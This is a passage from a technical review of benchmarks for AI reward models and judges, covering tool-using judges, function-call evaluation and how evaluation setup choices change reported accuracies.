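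One problem in the supplement to *MM-IFEngine* (2025) requires an explanation of a geometry exercise in 150 to 200 words. To prepare such a check, a language model selects the function that counts words and extracts the limits, 150 and 200. People review the choice, and the function can then test any response. When ARM-Thinker judges a response to the same problem, it selects its own word-count validator, enters the same limits, and receives true or false. If the label came from the first function, the validator repeats the computation that produced it.

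ARM-Thinker's 19 validators follow the checking scheme of *MM-IFEngine* and include counterparts to 15 of the 18 functions listed there. The other three functions check scientific notation, a separate word limit for each paragraph, and sentence counts that rise from one paragraph to the next. ARM-Thinker's four additional validators check how each paragraph begins, how each paragraph ends, the total number of keyword mentions, and the precision of percentages.

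A good reply to this objection is that the judge must still choose the right validator and fill in the right values. Ding and colleagues describe the choice of tool as the core challenge of these tasks. The base model's average on ARMBench-VL fell from 46.1% to 44.3% when it was allowed to use tools, so access alone is not enough. A judge in real use should also count words with a program, because language models are unreliable at it, which is why MM-IFEval has programmed checks.

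The reply works for requirements that a program can check. It doesn't cover tone, tense or the imitation of a sports commentator, and a high score on word limits is no evidence that a judge can assess those. How much of the track the validators can decide therefore matters. *MM-IFEngine* sorts its requirements into 32 types:

| How MM-IFEval checks the requirement | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
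| By program | 7 | Number of paragraphs, word limit, decimal places |
| By program and language model | 3 | Required or forbidden keywords |
| By language model, from the response alone | 16 | Tense, narrative perspective, cause and effect |
| By language model, against a response written without the requirement | 6 | Tone, imitation of a role, target audience |

Suppose the ARMBench-VL track contained equal numbers of every type, and the validators correctly judged every item in the ten types with programmed checks, which would be 31% of the items. If accuracy on the rest stayed at the base model's 45.4%, the score would be about 62.5%, 11 points below the actual 73.8%. To account for the whole gain, the validators would have to cover about 52% of the items and judge them all correctly.

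That is possible, because the types need not be equally common. Ding and colleagues selected the track for tool use, and they name output format and required keywords as typical requirements. If the share is lower than 52%, ARM-Thinker must also have improved at judging requirements that no validator covers. Separate accuracies for requirements with and without a matching validator would settle the question, but the published figure combines them.

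The track is largely in-domain for ARM-Thinker, whose training data included about 1,000 examples from MM-IFEngine, the pipeline that also generated the images and instructions for MM-IFEval. The track may also depend less on images than its name suggests. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example from MM-IFEval in which a model fully satisfies the written requirement without seeing the image. The validators read only text, so they judge such items without using the image.

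### OpenReward's test sets

Hu and colleagues tested OpenReward on 500 questions from Wikipedia, 500 about scientific research and 1,000 about medicine. A language model wrote each question from a document that contains the answer. One model then wrote a pair of answers, one from the document and one without it, which keeps differences of style small. The method is cheap, and no person labelled the responses, which are more than six times as long as those in RewardBench. Hu and colleagues made these pairs in the same way as OpenReward's 27,000 training pairs, so all three sets are in-domain for OpenReward.

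The label records which answer was written with access to the document. That answer is often the better one, because a model without the document may leave things out or invent them. But the label stays the same even when a model that already knows the subject writes a good answer unaided, or when a model that follows one document closely produces a narrow answer.

The search tools make the test somewhat circular. OpenReward's prompt lets the judge search Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv, and Hu and colleagues drew documents from the same kinds of source. A good search can therefore find the document used to write the better answer, and the judge then only has to see which response resembles it. This is a fair test of finding and using evidence, since ordinary fact-checking works in much the same way. But it is easier than real use, where a judge can't count on finding a document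 that was used to write one of the answers.

Some pairs may not require a search. One sample question asks how the Balanced Winnow classifier helps to sort French literary texts by genre. Answer A begins with a disclaimer that the information provided doesn't discuss the subject and that the response will rely on the model's own knowledge. Answer B names the competition in which the task arose, a detail missing from the question. The paper doesn't print the label for this pair, but a reader who knew how Hu and colleagues made their pairs would guess B without looking anything up. Training can teach a judge to spot such clues. The average score of RM-R1, which has no search tool, rose from 54.2% to 68.0% after training on the same data.

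### Scores far below chance

General-purpose models without tools had a strange pattern of scores on these sets. Chance is 50% on every set, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Medical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 53.4% |
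| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.0% |
| OpenReward | – | – | – | 91.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the label on only 330 of the 1,000 medical pairs (33%). Guessing would almost never score that low, so the model could often tell the two kinds of answer apart, but it usually preferred the one that Hu and colleagues had labelled as worse. Misread verdicts probably don't explain the low score, because the model scored 75% on the Wikipedia set.

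One explanation is that fluent text misled the judges. A model that answers from memory can write a broad, well-organised and confident response, and a judge that can't check the facts may prefer it to a careful answer tied to one document. If so, the set exposes the weakness that agentic reward models are meant to fix.

Alternatively, the labels may not track quality. The model that wrote the answers may have learned enough about common medical topics that its answer without the document could be just as accurate and more complete. In that case, DeepSeek-V3.1's preference for that answer would be correct.

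DeepSeek-V3.1 and the label disagreed on 670 pairs in the medical set. If one answer in each pair is better, either DeepSeek-V3.1 or the label was wrong each time they disagreed. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have been wrong on some pairs and the label on others. If the label was wrong on all 670, then 67% of the medical set is mislabelled, which is a high rate even for automatic labels.

All four judges agreed with the labels more often when they could search, although DeepSeek-V3.1 gained only one point. This offers some support for the labels, because good evidence should have moved the judges further from them if most were wrong. The support is weaker than it appears, because a judge that finds the source document may choose the answer that resembles it even when the other answer is just as good.

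Hu and colleagues also asked three volunteers to rate the judges' verdicts on 150 cases, 30 from each of five datasets. OpenReward's verdicts averaged 2.83 out of 3 for choosing the more factual response, and DeepSeek-V3.1's averaged 2.47. OpenReward agrees with the labels far more often than DeepSeek-V3.1 does, so these ratings also support the labels. But the ratings combine all five datasets, only 30 of the cases are medical, and the paper describes the volunteers as well educated without mentioning medical training.

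The labels probably carry some information about accuracy, but nobody has shown how much on the medical set. OpenReward's 91% is firm evidence that it can recognise which answer was written with the document, but it is much less certain that it picks the better medical answer nine times out of ten. Doctors could test this by rating a sample of the pairs without seeing the labels, especially those where DeepSeek-V3.1 disagrees with the label.

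### Newer tests and checks from 2026

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge long responses. In one test, which hides an error in a long text, success is related to where the error lies and how long the response is. An agentic reward model faces the same difficulty before its first search, because it has to notice a doubtful claim before it can look it up. Huang and colleagues also find that reward models that work as classifiers generalise better than generative ones trained on the same data, which is a reason for caution about agentic reward models, since they are generative.

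*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) updates the kind of source data used for the instruction-following track. It covers Chinese and English, and its programmed checks account for differences between the languages. It tests instruction following, but a team could turn its items into a test for judges, as Ding and colleagues did with MM-IFEval. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a judge with validators written for English would have to detect when its word counter does not apply.

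Keeping the evidence out of the judge's input is a stricter way to make tools necessary. *Agentic Reward Modeling: Verifying GUI Agent via Online Proactive Interaction* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for agents that operate a computer. Like VeriCUA, the verifier checks the agent's work inside the environment. It can run shell commands or Python, or use the computer itself. Sharper vision reduces a judge's need for the zoom tool in ARMBench-VL's perception track, where the judge has the whole image from the start, but it would not help a judge find a setting that never appears on the screen.

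## Tool-use benchmarks: solving a task and judging a tool call

Papers on reward models also report scores on "tool-use benchmarks", a name that covers two kinds of test. In the kind used for ARM-Thinker's tool-use scores, the reward model answers questions itself and may use tools to find the answers. In the other kind, which includes FC-RewardBench and Plan-RewardBench, it judges tool calls that another model has made. Neither kind directly measures how well a reward model judges with the help of its own tools, which ARMBench-VL was designed to measure.

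### Answering questions about large images

Ding and colleagues tested ARM-Thinker on V* Bench, MME-RealWorld, and the 4K and 8K image-resolution versions of HRBench. In all of these, the model answers a question about a high-resolution image, often about a small detail, and its answer is correct if it matches the known one. The model does not judge other models' responses. Zooming helps because a model may not be able to make out a small object until it crops and enlarges the area around it. An 8K image has four times as many pixels as a 4K image, so an object of the same size in pixels fills a quarter as much of the picture.

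| Model | V* Bench | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K | MME-RealWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 62.0% | 58.3% | 45.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 75.4% | 69.1% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 73.2% | 69.5% | 64.0% | 72.5% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 86.3% | 74.0% | 66.9% | 64.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.2% | 76.8% | 70.4% | 63.1% | 73.1% |
| Mini-o3 | 88.2% | 77.5% | 73.3% | 65.5% | 76.1% |
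| ARM-Thinker | 86.4% | 80.1% | 73.7% | 65.8% | 76.5% |

ARM-Thinker averages 9.6 points more than its base model. The gain is smallest on MME-RealWorld (7.3 points) and largest on V* Bench and HRBench 4K (11.0 points each). Zooming accounts for only part of the gain, since ARM-Thinker scores 82.2% on V* Bench even with its tools switched off.

ARM-Thinker leads Mini-o3, another team's model built to reason with a zoom tool, by only 0.4 points. Mini-o3 is 1.8 points ahead on V* Bench, and ARM-Thinker's lead comes mostly from HRBench 4K, where it is 2.6 points ahead. Ding and colleagues copied some of the other models' scores from the Mini-o3 paper instead of running those models themselves. A different prompt or answer-matching rule could easily move a score by more than 0.4 points, so the table shows that the two models are about equally good at these tasks, but not which is better.

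### How ARM-Thinker learned to zoom

Ding and colleagues write that DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 were trained on demonstrations of tool use, but that ARM-Thinker learned to call tools "without explicit tool-use supervision in its training data". If so, rewards alone would be enough to teach tool use, and developers would not need to collect demonstrations.

The paper's account of the training contradicts this. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had stronger vision-language models work through training examples in the same tool loop. ARM-Thinker then learned to imitate the transcripts that had the right format, a correct result and successful tool calls. The stated aim was to "initialize the model with structured reasoning and correct tool-use behaviors". These transcripts are demonstrations, and about 4,000 of them show image zooming. The first stage of reinforcement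 learning then gave a bonus for any reasonable attempt to call a tool, regardless of the final verdict.

Reinforcement learning may still have taught ARM-Thinker when to zoom and how often. Ding and colleagues turned most of their task data into preference pairs, so ARM-Thinker practised zooming largely as a judge. Its gains on V* Bench and HRBench suggest that this practice also made it better at answering questions, but they don't suggest that a model that answers well will judge well.

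### Good solvers can be poor judges

An example in the prompt that Ding and colleagues used to build ARMBench-VL shows how solving a task differs from judging answers to it. The original question asks which animal is tattooed on a woman's arm, so a model has to find the arm, enlarge it and name the animal. The judging version asks for a detailed description of the woman, with a focus on her arm, and provides two confident descriptions. A judge must pick out their disagreement about the tattoo from all the other details before it knows where to zoom. It must then give that difference more weight than style or completeness.

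Ding and colleagues ran six models on both kinds of task. The perception track of ARMBench-VL is a good match for V* Bench because some of its questions come from that benchmark.

| Model | Solving: V* Bench | Judging: perception track of ARMBench-VL |
|---|---|---|
| ARM-Thinker | 86.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.4% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.6% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.1% | 56.7% |
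| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 61.8% |

Apart from ARM-Thinker, the models that solve more questions judge less accurately. The only exception involves the two InternVL models. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 82.2% of the V* questions correctly, but its judging accuracy is 47.6%, little better than chance (about 45.8%). GPT-4o solves the fewest questions and is the most accurate judge of the five.

The table shows that a solving score can't substitute for a judging score. It doesn't show that skill at solving harms judging, because five models are too few, the perception track also includes questions from VisualProbe, and some of the V* scores may be among the copied ones. ARM-Thinker is the only one of the six that Ding and colleagues trained to judge with a zoom tool, and the evidence that it judges image details well is its 67.6% on the perception track, not its 86.4% on V* Bench.

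### A function call with one wrong number

The other kind of tool-use benchmark tests whether a reward model can recognise a good tool call. Developers give a language model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and parameters. The language model replies with a function's name and a value for each parameter. Software then runs the call, which can be wrong even if it is well formed.

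Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, give an example. A user wants to know whether a lightly active person who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall will get type 2 diabetes. The available function, `diabetes_prediction`, takes the weight in pounds, the height in inches and one of five activity levels. The call in the example contains these values:

- weight: 150
- height: 68
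- activity level: "lightly active"

The call uses the right function and includes all three parameters with values of the right type, but it gives the height as 68 inches, and 5 feet 10 inches is 70. Running the call wouldn't expose the mistake, because the function accepts 68 and returns a prediction for a shorter person. A judge has to convert the height itself, either in its reasoning or with a calculator.

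### The match score

A rule can measure how far such a call is from the correct one if the correct one is known. Li and colleagues, who wrote *One Model to Critique Them All*, used a rule of this kind to label the training data for their ToolRM. (Agarwal and colleagues, who work at IBM, gave their reward models the same name, but IBM's ToolRM returns a single number instead of a written judgement.)

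The score is 0 if the response has a different number of calls from the reference answer, or if it repeats an identical call. Otherwise it is

$$s_i=\max_{\hat c\,\in\,\hat C}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{name}(c_i^*)=\text{name}(\hat c)\big]\cdot \text{sim}(c_i^*,\hat c),\qquad \hat s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Here $c_i^*$ is one of the $N$ calls in the reference answer and $\hat C$ is the list of calls in the response. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the function names match and 0 if they don't. The similarity, sim, is the number of parameters that have the same value in both calls, divided by the number of distinct parameters that appear in either. Each reference call receives the score of its best match in the response, and $\hat s$ is the average of these scores. A response with no calls scores 1 if the reference has none either.

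For the diabetes request, the rule gives these scores:

| Response | Match score |
|---|---|
| Correct call, with height 70 | 1 |
| Height 68, everything else correct | 2/3 |
| Height 68, plus an invented parameter for age | 2/4 |
| Correct values, but a different function | 0 |
| Correct call, plus a second call that nobody needed | 0 |

The rule takes little compute and is consistent, but it measures overlap with one reference answer, not the harm a mistake does. A height of 6 inches would also score 2/3, and so would "150 lbs" in place of 150, even if the software could read it. The formula also lets one call in the response match two reference calls. Suppose the reference asks for the weather in Paris on Monday and on Tuesday. A response with the correct Monday call and a call to an unrelated function scores 0.75, because the Monday call also earns half a point as the closest match for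 Tuesday.

Li and colleagues paired responses to the same conversation and labelled the one with the higher match score as better, so the response labelled better can still be wrong. For example, a call with height 68 is labelled better than one with height 68 and weight 160, which scores 1/3. They first tried to train a pointwise model to predict the score, but switched to pairs because the model learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls.

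### Single calls: FC-RewardBench

Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench from the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of how well models call functions. They took the requests, function descriptions and correct calls from BFCL. To get incorrect calls, they ran 25 models on the same requests, kept the outputs that differed from the correct calls, and picked one per request. The benchmark contains 1,500 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect call for the same request.

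The most common mistake is a wrong parameter value (650 pairs), such as setting the number of players to 5 instead of 6. In 403 pairs the function name is wrong, and in 245 the number of functions is wrong. The other 202 have missing or unexpected parameters, wrong data types or a faulty format.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight reward models that do well on RewardBench and six large language models as judges. None of the fourteen called a tool while judging. The language models, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, all scored above 80%, and most of the reward models did worse. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of IBM's ToolRM scored highest, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

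Two variants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, wrote 687 of the 1,500 wrong calls in FC-RewardBench (46%). IBM's ToolRM also had an advantage over the other judges. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on mistakes collected from 11 models, and the other judges may not have been trained on mistakes by these models. Six of the 11 wrote 728 of the benchmark's wrong calls, and function-calling variants of the Qwen models among them wrote another 360, so the errors in about 73% of FC-RewardBench are close to in-domain for ToolRM. It can't have memorised the test, because its training requests came from other datasets and Agarwal and colleagues replaced the function and parameter names in them with random strings.

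### Responses in a dialogue: TRBench-BFCL

Li and colleagues objected that the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench are too easy for strong judges to spot and that the benchmark covers only single-turn requests. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, adds tasks from BFCL in which a user and an assistant exchange several messages. The judge reads the conversation so far and compares two responses. The wrong responses come from seven strong models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks.

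In a long dialogue it can be hard to tell which call caused a failure, so Li and colleagues looked for the turn in which the model's run departed from the reference solution. They combined all the model's calls in that turn into one response and compared it with all the reference calls for the same turn. These labels rely on BFCL's own checks, such as whether the files or accounts involved end up in the right state, and not on the match score.

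| Judge | Kind | Accuracy, weighted by items | Accuracy on multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (base model) | Generative | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 59.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Generative | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| ToolRM (Li and colleagues) | Generative | 71.9% | 52.1% |

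ToolRM gained 14.3 points over its base model. Li and colleagues left BFCL tasks out of the training data, so the tasks are out-of-domain. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote responses for both the training set and the benchmark.

Readers should not compare the scalar models in this table directly with the generative ones. As in JudgeBench, the generative judges must be right in both orders, so their chance level is 25%, against 50% for the scalar models. If a generative judge is right in both orders on a share $b$ of the pairs, its ordinary accuracy $a$, averaged over the two orders, lies in this range:

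$$b \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1+b}{2}$$

The upper limit applies if the judge is right in exactly one order on every remaining pair. ToolRM's range is 71.9% to 85.9%, so its lead over InternLM2-7B-Reward is probably larger than the 0.7 points in the table.

The same calculation weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that scalar models may generalise better to tool use than generative ones. Skywork-Critic, a generative judge with 70 billion parameters, scored 60.3%, about 10 points below the scalar Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters and, according to Li and colleagues, similar training data. But Skywork-Critic's ordinary accuracy could be anywhere between 60.3% and 80.2%, and the scalar model's 70.2% is in the middle of that range. Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about long responses, so the suggestion may still be true, but the scores on TRBench-BFCL don't establish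 it.

### Single steps: ToolPRMBench

A process reward model scores the steps of a task one at a time, so that an agent can drop a bad plan early instead of finding out at the end. *ToolPRMBench* tests this with 984 samples from four existing tests of tool use: ToolTalk, GTA, BFCL and ToolSandbox. (A breakdown in the appendix adds up to 987.)

The benchmark's wrong actions come from two sampling methods. In offline sampling, a model follows the reference solution up to a certain step and then proposes the next action. If the proposal differs in substance from the reference action, it is used as the wrong action. In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task alone. If it fails, a language model finds the first incorrect step and writes a corrected version. Online sampling captures mistakes that result from earlier ones, but its labels are less clean than those from offline sampling.

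Both can produce false labels, because a proposal may differ from the reference and be equally good, and a language model may blame the wrong step. The builders had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 vote on whether the action labelled correct was better. They kept samples with three votes in favour, discarded those with none, and had people check some of the rest. People agreed with the result 96% of the time on 100 random samples.

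One BFCL sample shows how fine the distinctions can be. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder called `backup_tests`. The wrong action is a copy command with full file paths. This would work on most computers, but the copy tool in this test accepts only files and folders in the current directory, so the correct action is to change directory first. A judge that relies on general knowledge of computers will prefer the wrong action. To choose correctly, a judge has to read the tool's description and keep track of the agent's current directory.

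| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (base model of ToolPRM) | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

ToolPRM-GRPO, trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. Its training data came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, with separate instructions for training and testing, so those two columns are in-domain. On GTA and ToolTalk, which it was not trained on, it averages 79.0%, against 84.9% for GPT-5 and 92.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It still improved on its base model by about 14 points on these two subsets, while a version trained only to imitate correct choices got worse.

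The BFCL column is also odd because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both score below the 50% chance level. Specialised rules like the copy tool's could plausibly explain this. But the same two models had voted on the labels, so both had agreed with the label of any sample that passed unanimously. Either many of the BFCL samples passed with mixed votes, or the models judged the samples differently when the prompt changed. In both cases, the BFCL labels warrant more human checks than the others.

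### Whole trajectories: Plan-RewardBench and Agent-RewardBench

*Aligning Agents via Planning* introduces Plan-RewardBench, in which the judge compares two complete attempts at the same task, including all messages, tool calls and results. The tasks come from Toucan, a collection of tool environments with real tool outputs, and fall into four families. In one, the agent should refuse a harmful request. In another, the available tools are irrelevant or missing, and the agent should say so instead of inventing a result. The other two cover complex planning and recovery from errors.

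About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models, some good and some bad. Another 8% contain errors inserted by rule, such as a dropped constraint or an identical retry after a failure. The remaining 22% include small edits to good attempts, which change what the agent writes but leave the tool calls and outputs unchanged. For example, the agent may then rely on an outdated constraint or recommend a weaker alternative.

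Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 under a set of rules for its family, and the median became its score. Trajectories with conflicting scores were reviewed again. A separate judge then compared the two trajectories in each pair, and only pairs where its preference matched the scores were kept. This filtering removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes pairs that are difficult for language models and favours judges that score similarly to the panel.

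Two people also compared the trajectories in 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 for refusals and 0.71 for complex planning. If both choices were equally common, the two annotators made the same choice on 93% of refusal pairs and about 86% of complex planning pairs. These values measure the annotators' agreement with each other, not with the benchmark's labels.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* reports that scalar reward models, generative reward models and general language models all lose accuracy sharply on long trajectories. The trajectories range from 2 to 64 turns and average 10.6. A long trajectory gives a judge more tool outputs to remember and more chances to miss a false statement. But short trajectories come mostly from the family with irrelevant or missing tools, and long ones from planning and recovery, where people also agreed less. Some of the drop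 may therefore come from harder tasks and less certain labels. Comparing short and long trajectories within one family would separate the effect of length from that of task family.

Agent-RewardBench (Men et al., 2025) tests reward models on multimodal agents and covers perception, planning and safety. *Aligning Agents via Planning* classes it as a test of single steps, but *ToolPRMBench* lists it as a web benchmark without step-level evaluation. AgentRewardBench, without the hyphen, is a different benchmark that covers whole trajectories of web agents, and the similar name may have added to the confusion.

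### Why the scores do not form one ranking

The six general language models tested on FC-RewardBench all scored above 80%. Leading general models scored 58% to 64% on TRBench-BFCL, and the three commercial ones tested on ToolPRMBench scored 73% to 75%. These scores do not establish that responses in a dialogue are the hardest to judge, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. TRBench-BFCL counts a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. The wrong examples come from models of very different strength, and the three papers tested different sets of judges.

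Even with identical scoring rules, the benchmarks would measure different skills, because they differ in how much of the agent's work the judge has to assess. Suppose the agent with the copy task uses full paths, gets an error message, changes directory and copies the files correctly. The first call looks fine when judged alone, without the current directory. It is wrong when judged as a step, because it breaks the tool's rule. The whole trajectory may still be the better of two, since the agent detected and fixed its mistake, which the recovery tasks in Plan-RewardBench reward.

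There is also no formula for converting a score on steps into a score on trajectories. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right about 90% of steps would be right about every step of a ten-step trajectory only 35% of the time. It could still pick the better of two trajectories far more often than that, because a single serious error may decide the comparison. It could also do worse if it accepts every step of a plan that never reaches the goal.

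Comparisons within one benchmark are safer, as long as the judges are scored by the same rule and the reader knows which of them trained on similar data. High scores on several of these benchmarks are weaker evidence of general ability because FC-RewardBench, TRBench-BFCL and part of ToolPRMBench all come from BFCL. A reward model that has learned BFCL's functions and conventions could do well on all three without being better at judging calls to tools it has never seen.

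## How the evaluation setup changes the score

A benchmark fixes the prompts, responses and labels, but the people who run the test choose the rest of the setup, and each choice can raise or lower a reward model's accuracy.

| Part of the setup | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Judging format | Separate scores can tie, while a choice between two responses can't |
| Prompt | It tells the judge what to value and how to write the verdict |
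| Order of the responses | A judge that favours the first response does better when the better response comes first |
| Ties | They can count as half correct or as wrong |
| Unreadable outputs | Testers can count a missing verdict as wrong, guess one or run the judge again |
| Tools | A judge can compute or look up what it would otherwise estimate |
| Call limit | A judge that reaches the limit may never give a verdict |
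| Search corpus and date | The evidence may be missing or out of date |
| Number of runs | A majority vote over several runs is usually more accurate than one run |

Together, choices in the evaluation setup can change a score by more than the gains that papers report. RM-R1, a judge that reasons in text, scores 85.2% on RewardBench in the TIR-Judge paper and 68.34% in the OpenReward paper. This difference of about 17 points is hard to interpret without first examining each part of the setup.

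### Scoring one response or comparing two

Xu and colleagues tested several models in the pointwise and pairwise formats. On RewardBench, every model in this table scored much higher in the pairwise format, where it was given both responses together. TIR-Judge-Zero is the version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model, and the other three models judged without tools.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Difference in points |
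|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.7% | 93.4% | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 76.5% | 86.0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 87.0% | 7.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 81.4% | 89.1% | 7.7 |

Ties probably explain part of the difference. A pointwise judge may give two good answers the same score, such as 9 out of 10, while a pairwise judge has to choose between them. If Gemini was right on 93.4% of the pairs where it scored the two answers differently, ties on 29% of all pairs would lower its accuracy to 80.7%, counting each tie as half a point. Counting ties as wrong would lower it to 66%.

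The results by category fit this explanation. The gap between Gemini's scores is largest on ordinary chat (71.8% against 95.0%), where both answers are often acceptable, and smallest on safety (93.0% against 97.5%), where one answer usually refuses and the other complies. But a second response also gives the judge information. If two solutions to a maths problem first differ at the fourth step, the judge can focus on that step. Separating the two effects would require the share of ties, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

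The format can also reverse a ranking. RRM-7B, another text-only judge, works only in the pairwise format and scores 82.2% on RewardBench. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B is 0.8 points behind it when judging pointwise and 6.9 points ahead when judging pairwise. But pairwise judging doesn't always raise the score. On PPE Correctness, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores 60.6% pointwise and 60.4% pairwise.

### Scores far below 50%

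On CodeJudgeBench, a test of how well models judge code, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores 34.5% pairwise and only 16.6% pointwise. Ties can't explain this, because a judge that tied on every pair would score 50%. Let $r$, $w$ and $t$ be the shares of pairs on which the judge is right, wrong and tied. The score $S$ under Xu and colleagues' rule is

$$S = r + \tfrac{1}{2}t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w - r = 1 - 2S$$

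With $S = 0.166$, the judge would have preferred the wrong program on at least 67% of the pairs. This is unlikely, because reversing its verdicts would then produce a good judge.

Missing verdicts are a more plausible cause. Suppose that the 4B model was as accurate as Qwen3-8B whenever it gave a verdict, and that missing verdicts counted as wrong. Then 43% of its outputs would have to lack a verdict to match its pairwise scores. In pointwise judging, a pair fails if either of its two scores is missing, so 45% of outputs would have to lack a score to match the pointwise results. The two estimates are close, as expected if the same problem affected both formats. The model also scores low on other hard material, such as the code in JudgeBench (35.4% pointwise) and the science questions from GPQA (38.0%), where a long analysis could run out of space before the verdict.

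This remains a guess, because Xu and colleagues' appendix gives a rule for ties but none for outputs without a verdict. They report format errors below 1% for the untrained Qwen model, but that figure comes from an analysis of the 8B models.

TIR-Judge-Zero 4B scores 61.5% pointwise on CodeJudgeBench, about 45 points more than the model it started from. If the original model scored low because it failed to give verdicts, much of the gain comes from learning to reach a verdict, which is useful but different from learning to judge code.

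### The order of the responses

Suppose a judge picks the better response on 60% of pairs and the worse one on 10%, in either order. On the other 30%, it picks whichever response comes first. The judge scores 90% if the better response always comes first and 60% if it always comes second. It averages 75% if the order is random. If a pair counts as correct only when the judge picks the better response in both orders, it scores 60%.

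Xu and colleagues showed each pair of responses in a single random order, following *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM. JudgeBench's own rule requires the right verdict in both orders. Xu and colleagues' JudgeBench results may mix the two rules, because some of the scores come from earlier papers. One of these is 42.0% for J1-8B, a text-only judge. That would be below the 50% expected from guessing with one random order, but well above the 25% expected from guessing when both verdicts must be right.

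GPT-4o's 56.6% on JudgeBench is also a copied score. If it follows the stricter rule, GPT-4o's accuracy in a single order could be anywhere from 56.6% to 78.3%. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B's 72.0% falls inside that range, so the 15-point gap may not mean that it is more accurate than GPT-4o.

### What the prompt asks for

The prompts for these judges set different criteria. RRM's include helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail. TIR-Judge's prompt for judging with tools tells the judge to focus strictly on correctness and ignore style unless it affects compliance with the instruction. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style, so a prompt that includes detail as a criterion could push a judge towards the wrong answer.

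*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompts the judge to decide first whether the task is chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself before critically reading the responses. For a chat task, it writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight.

An example from the RM-R1 paper illustrates how a judge's criteria can change its verdict. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms, some of which, such as painful red or yellow skin lesions, are not typical. Response B gives seven with explanations. One judge uses relevance, breadth and clarity as its criteria and picks A. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight, 40%, and picks B. Because the two judges were also trained differently, the example doesn't show how much of the disagreement is due to the criteria.

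Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge, each with a different prompt. On RewardBench, the version with a plain prompt scored 89.5%, the version whose prompt asked for criteria scored 90.1%, and the version whose prompt also asked for the type of task scored 90.8%. The prompts differed in training as well as in testing, so changing the prompt only after training could have a smaller or larger effect than these 1.3 points.

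### One model, two scores

The TIR-Judge and OpenReward papers both compare their models with RM-R1 and RRM-7B. The TIR-Judge paper gives these two models the same RewardBench scores as the papers that introduced them, but the OpenReward paper gives them lower scores.

| Judge | Earlier published score | Xu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7B, instruct version) | 85.2% | 85.2% | 68.34% |
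| RRM-7B | 82.2% | 82.2% | 78.54% |
| JudgeLRM | 75.2% | – | 74.45% |
| OpenReward (7B) | – | – | 77.66% |

The earlier scores for RM-R1 and JudgeLRM come from Chen and colleagues, and the one for RRM-7B comes from *Reward Reasoning Model*.

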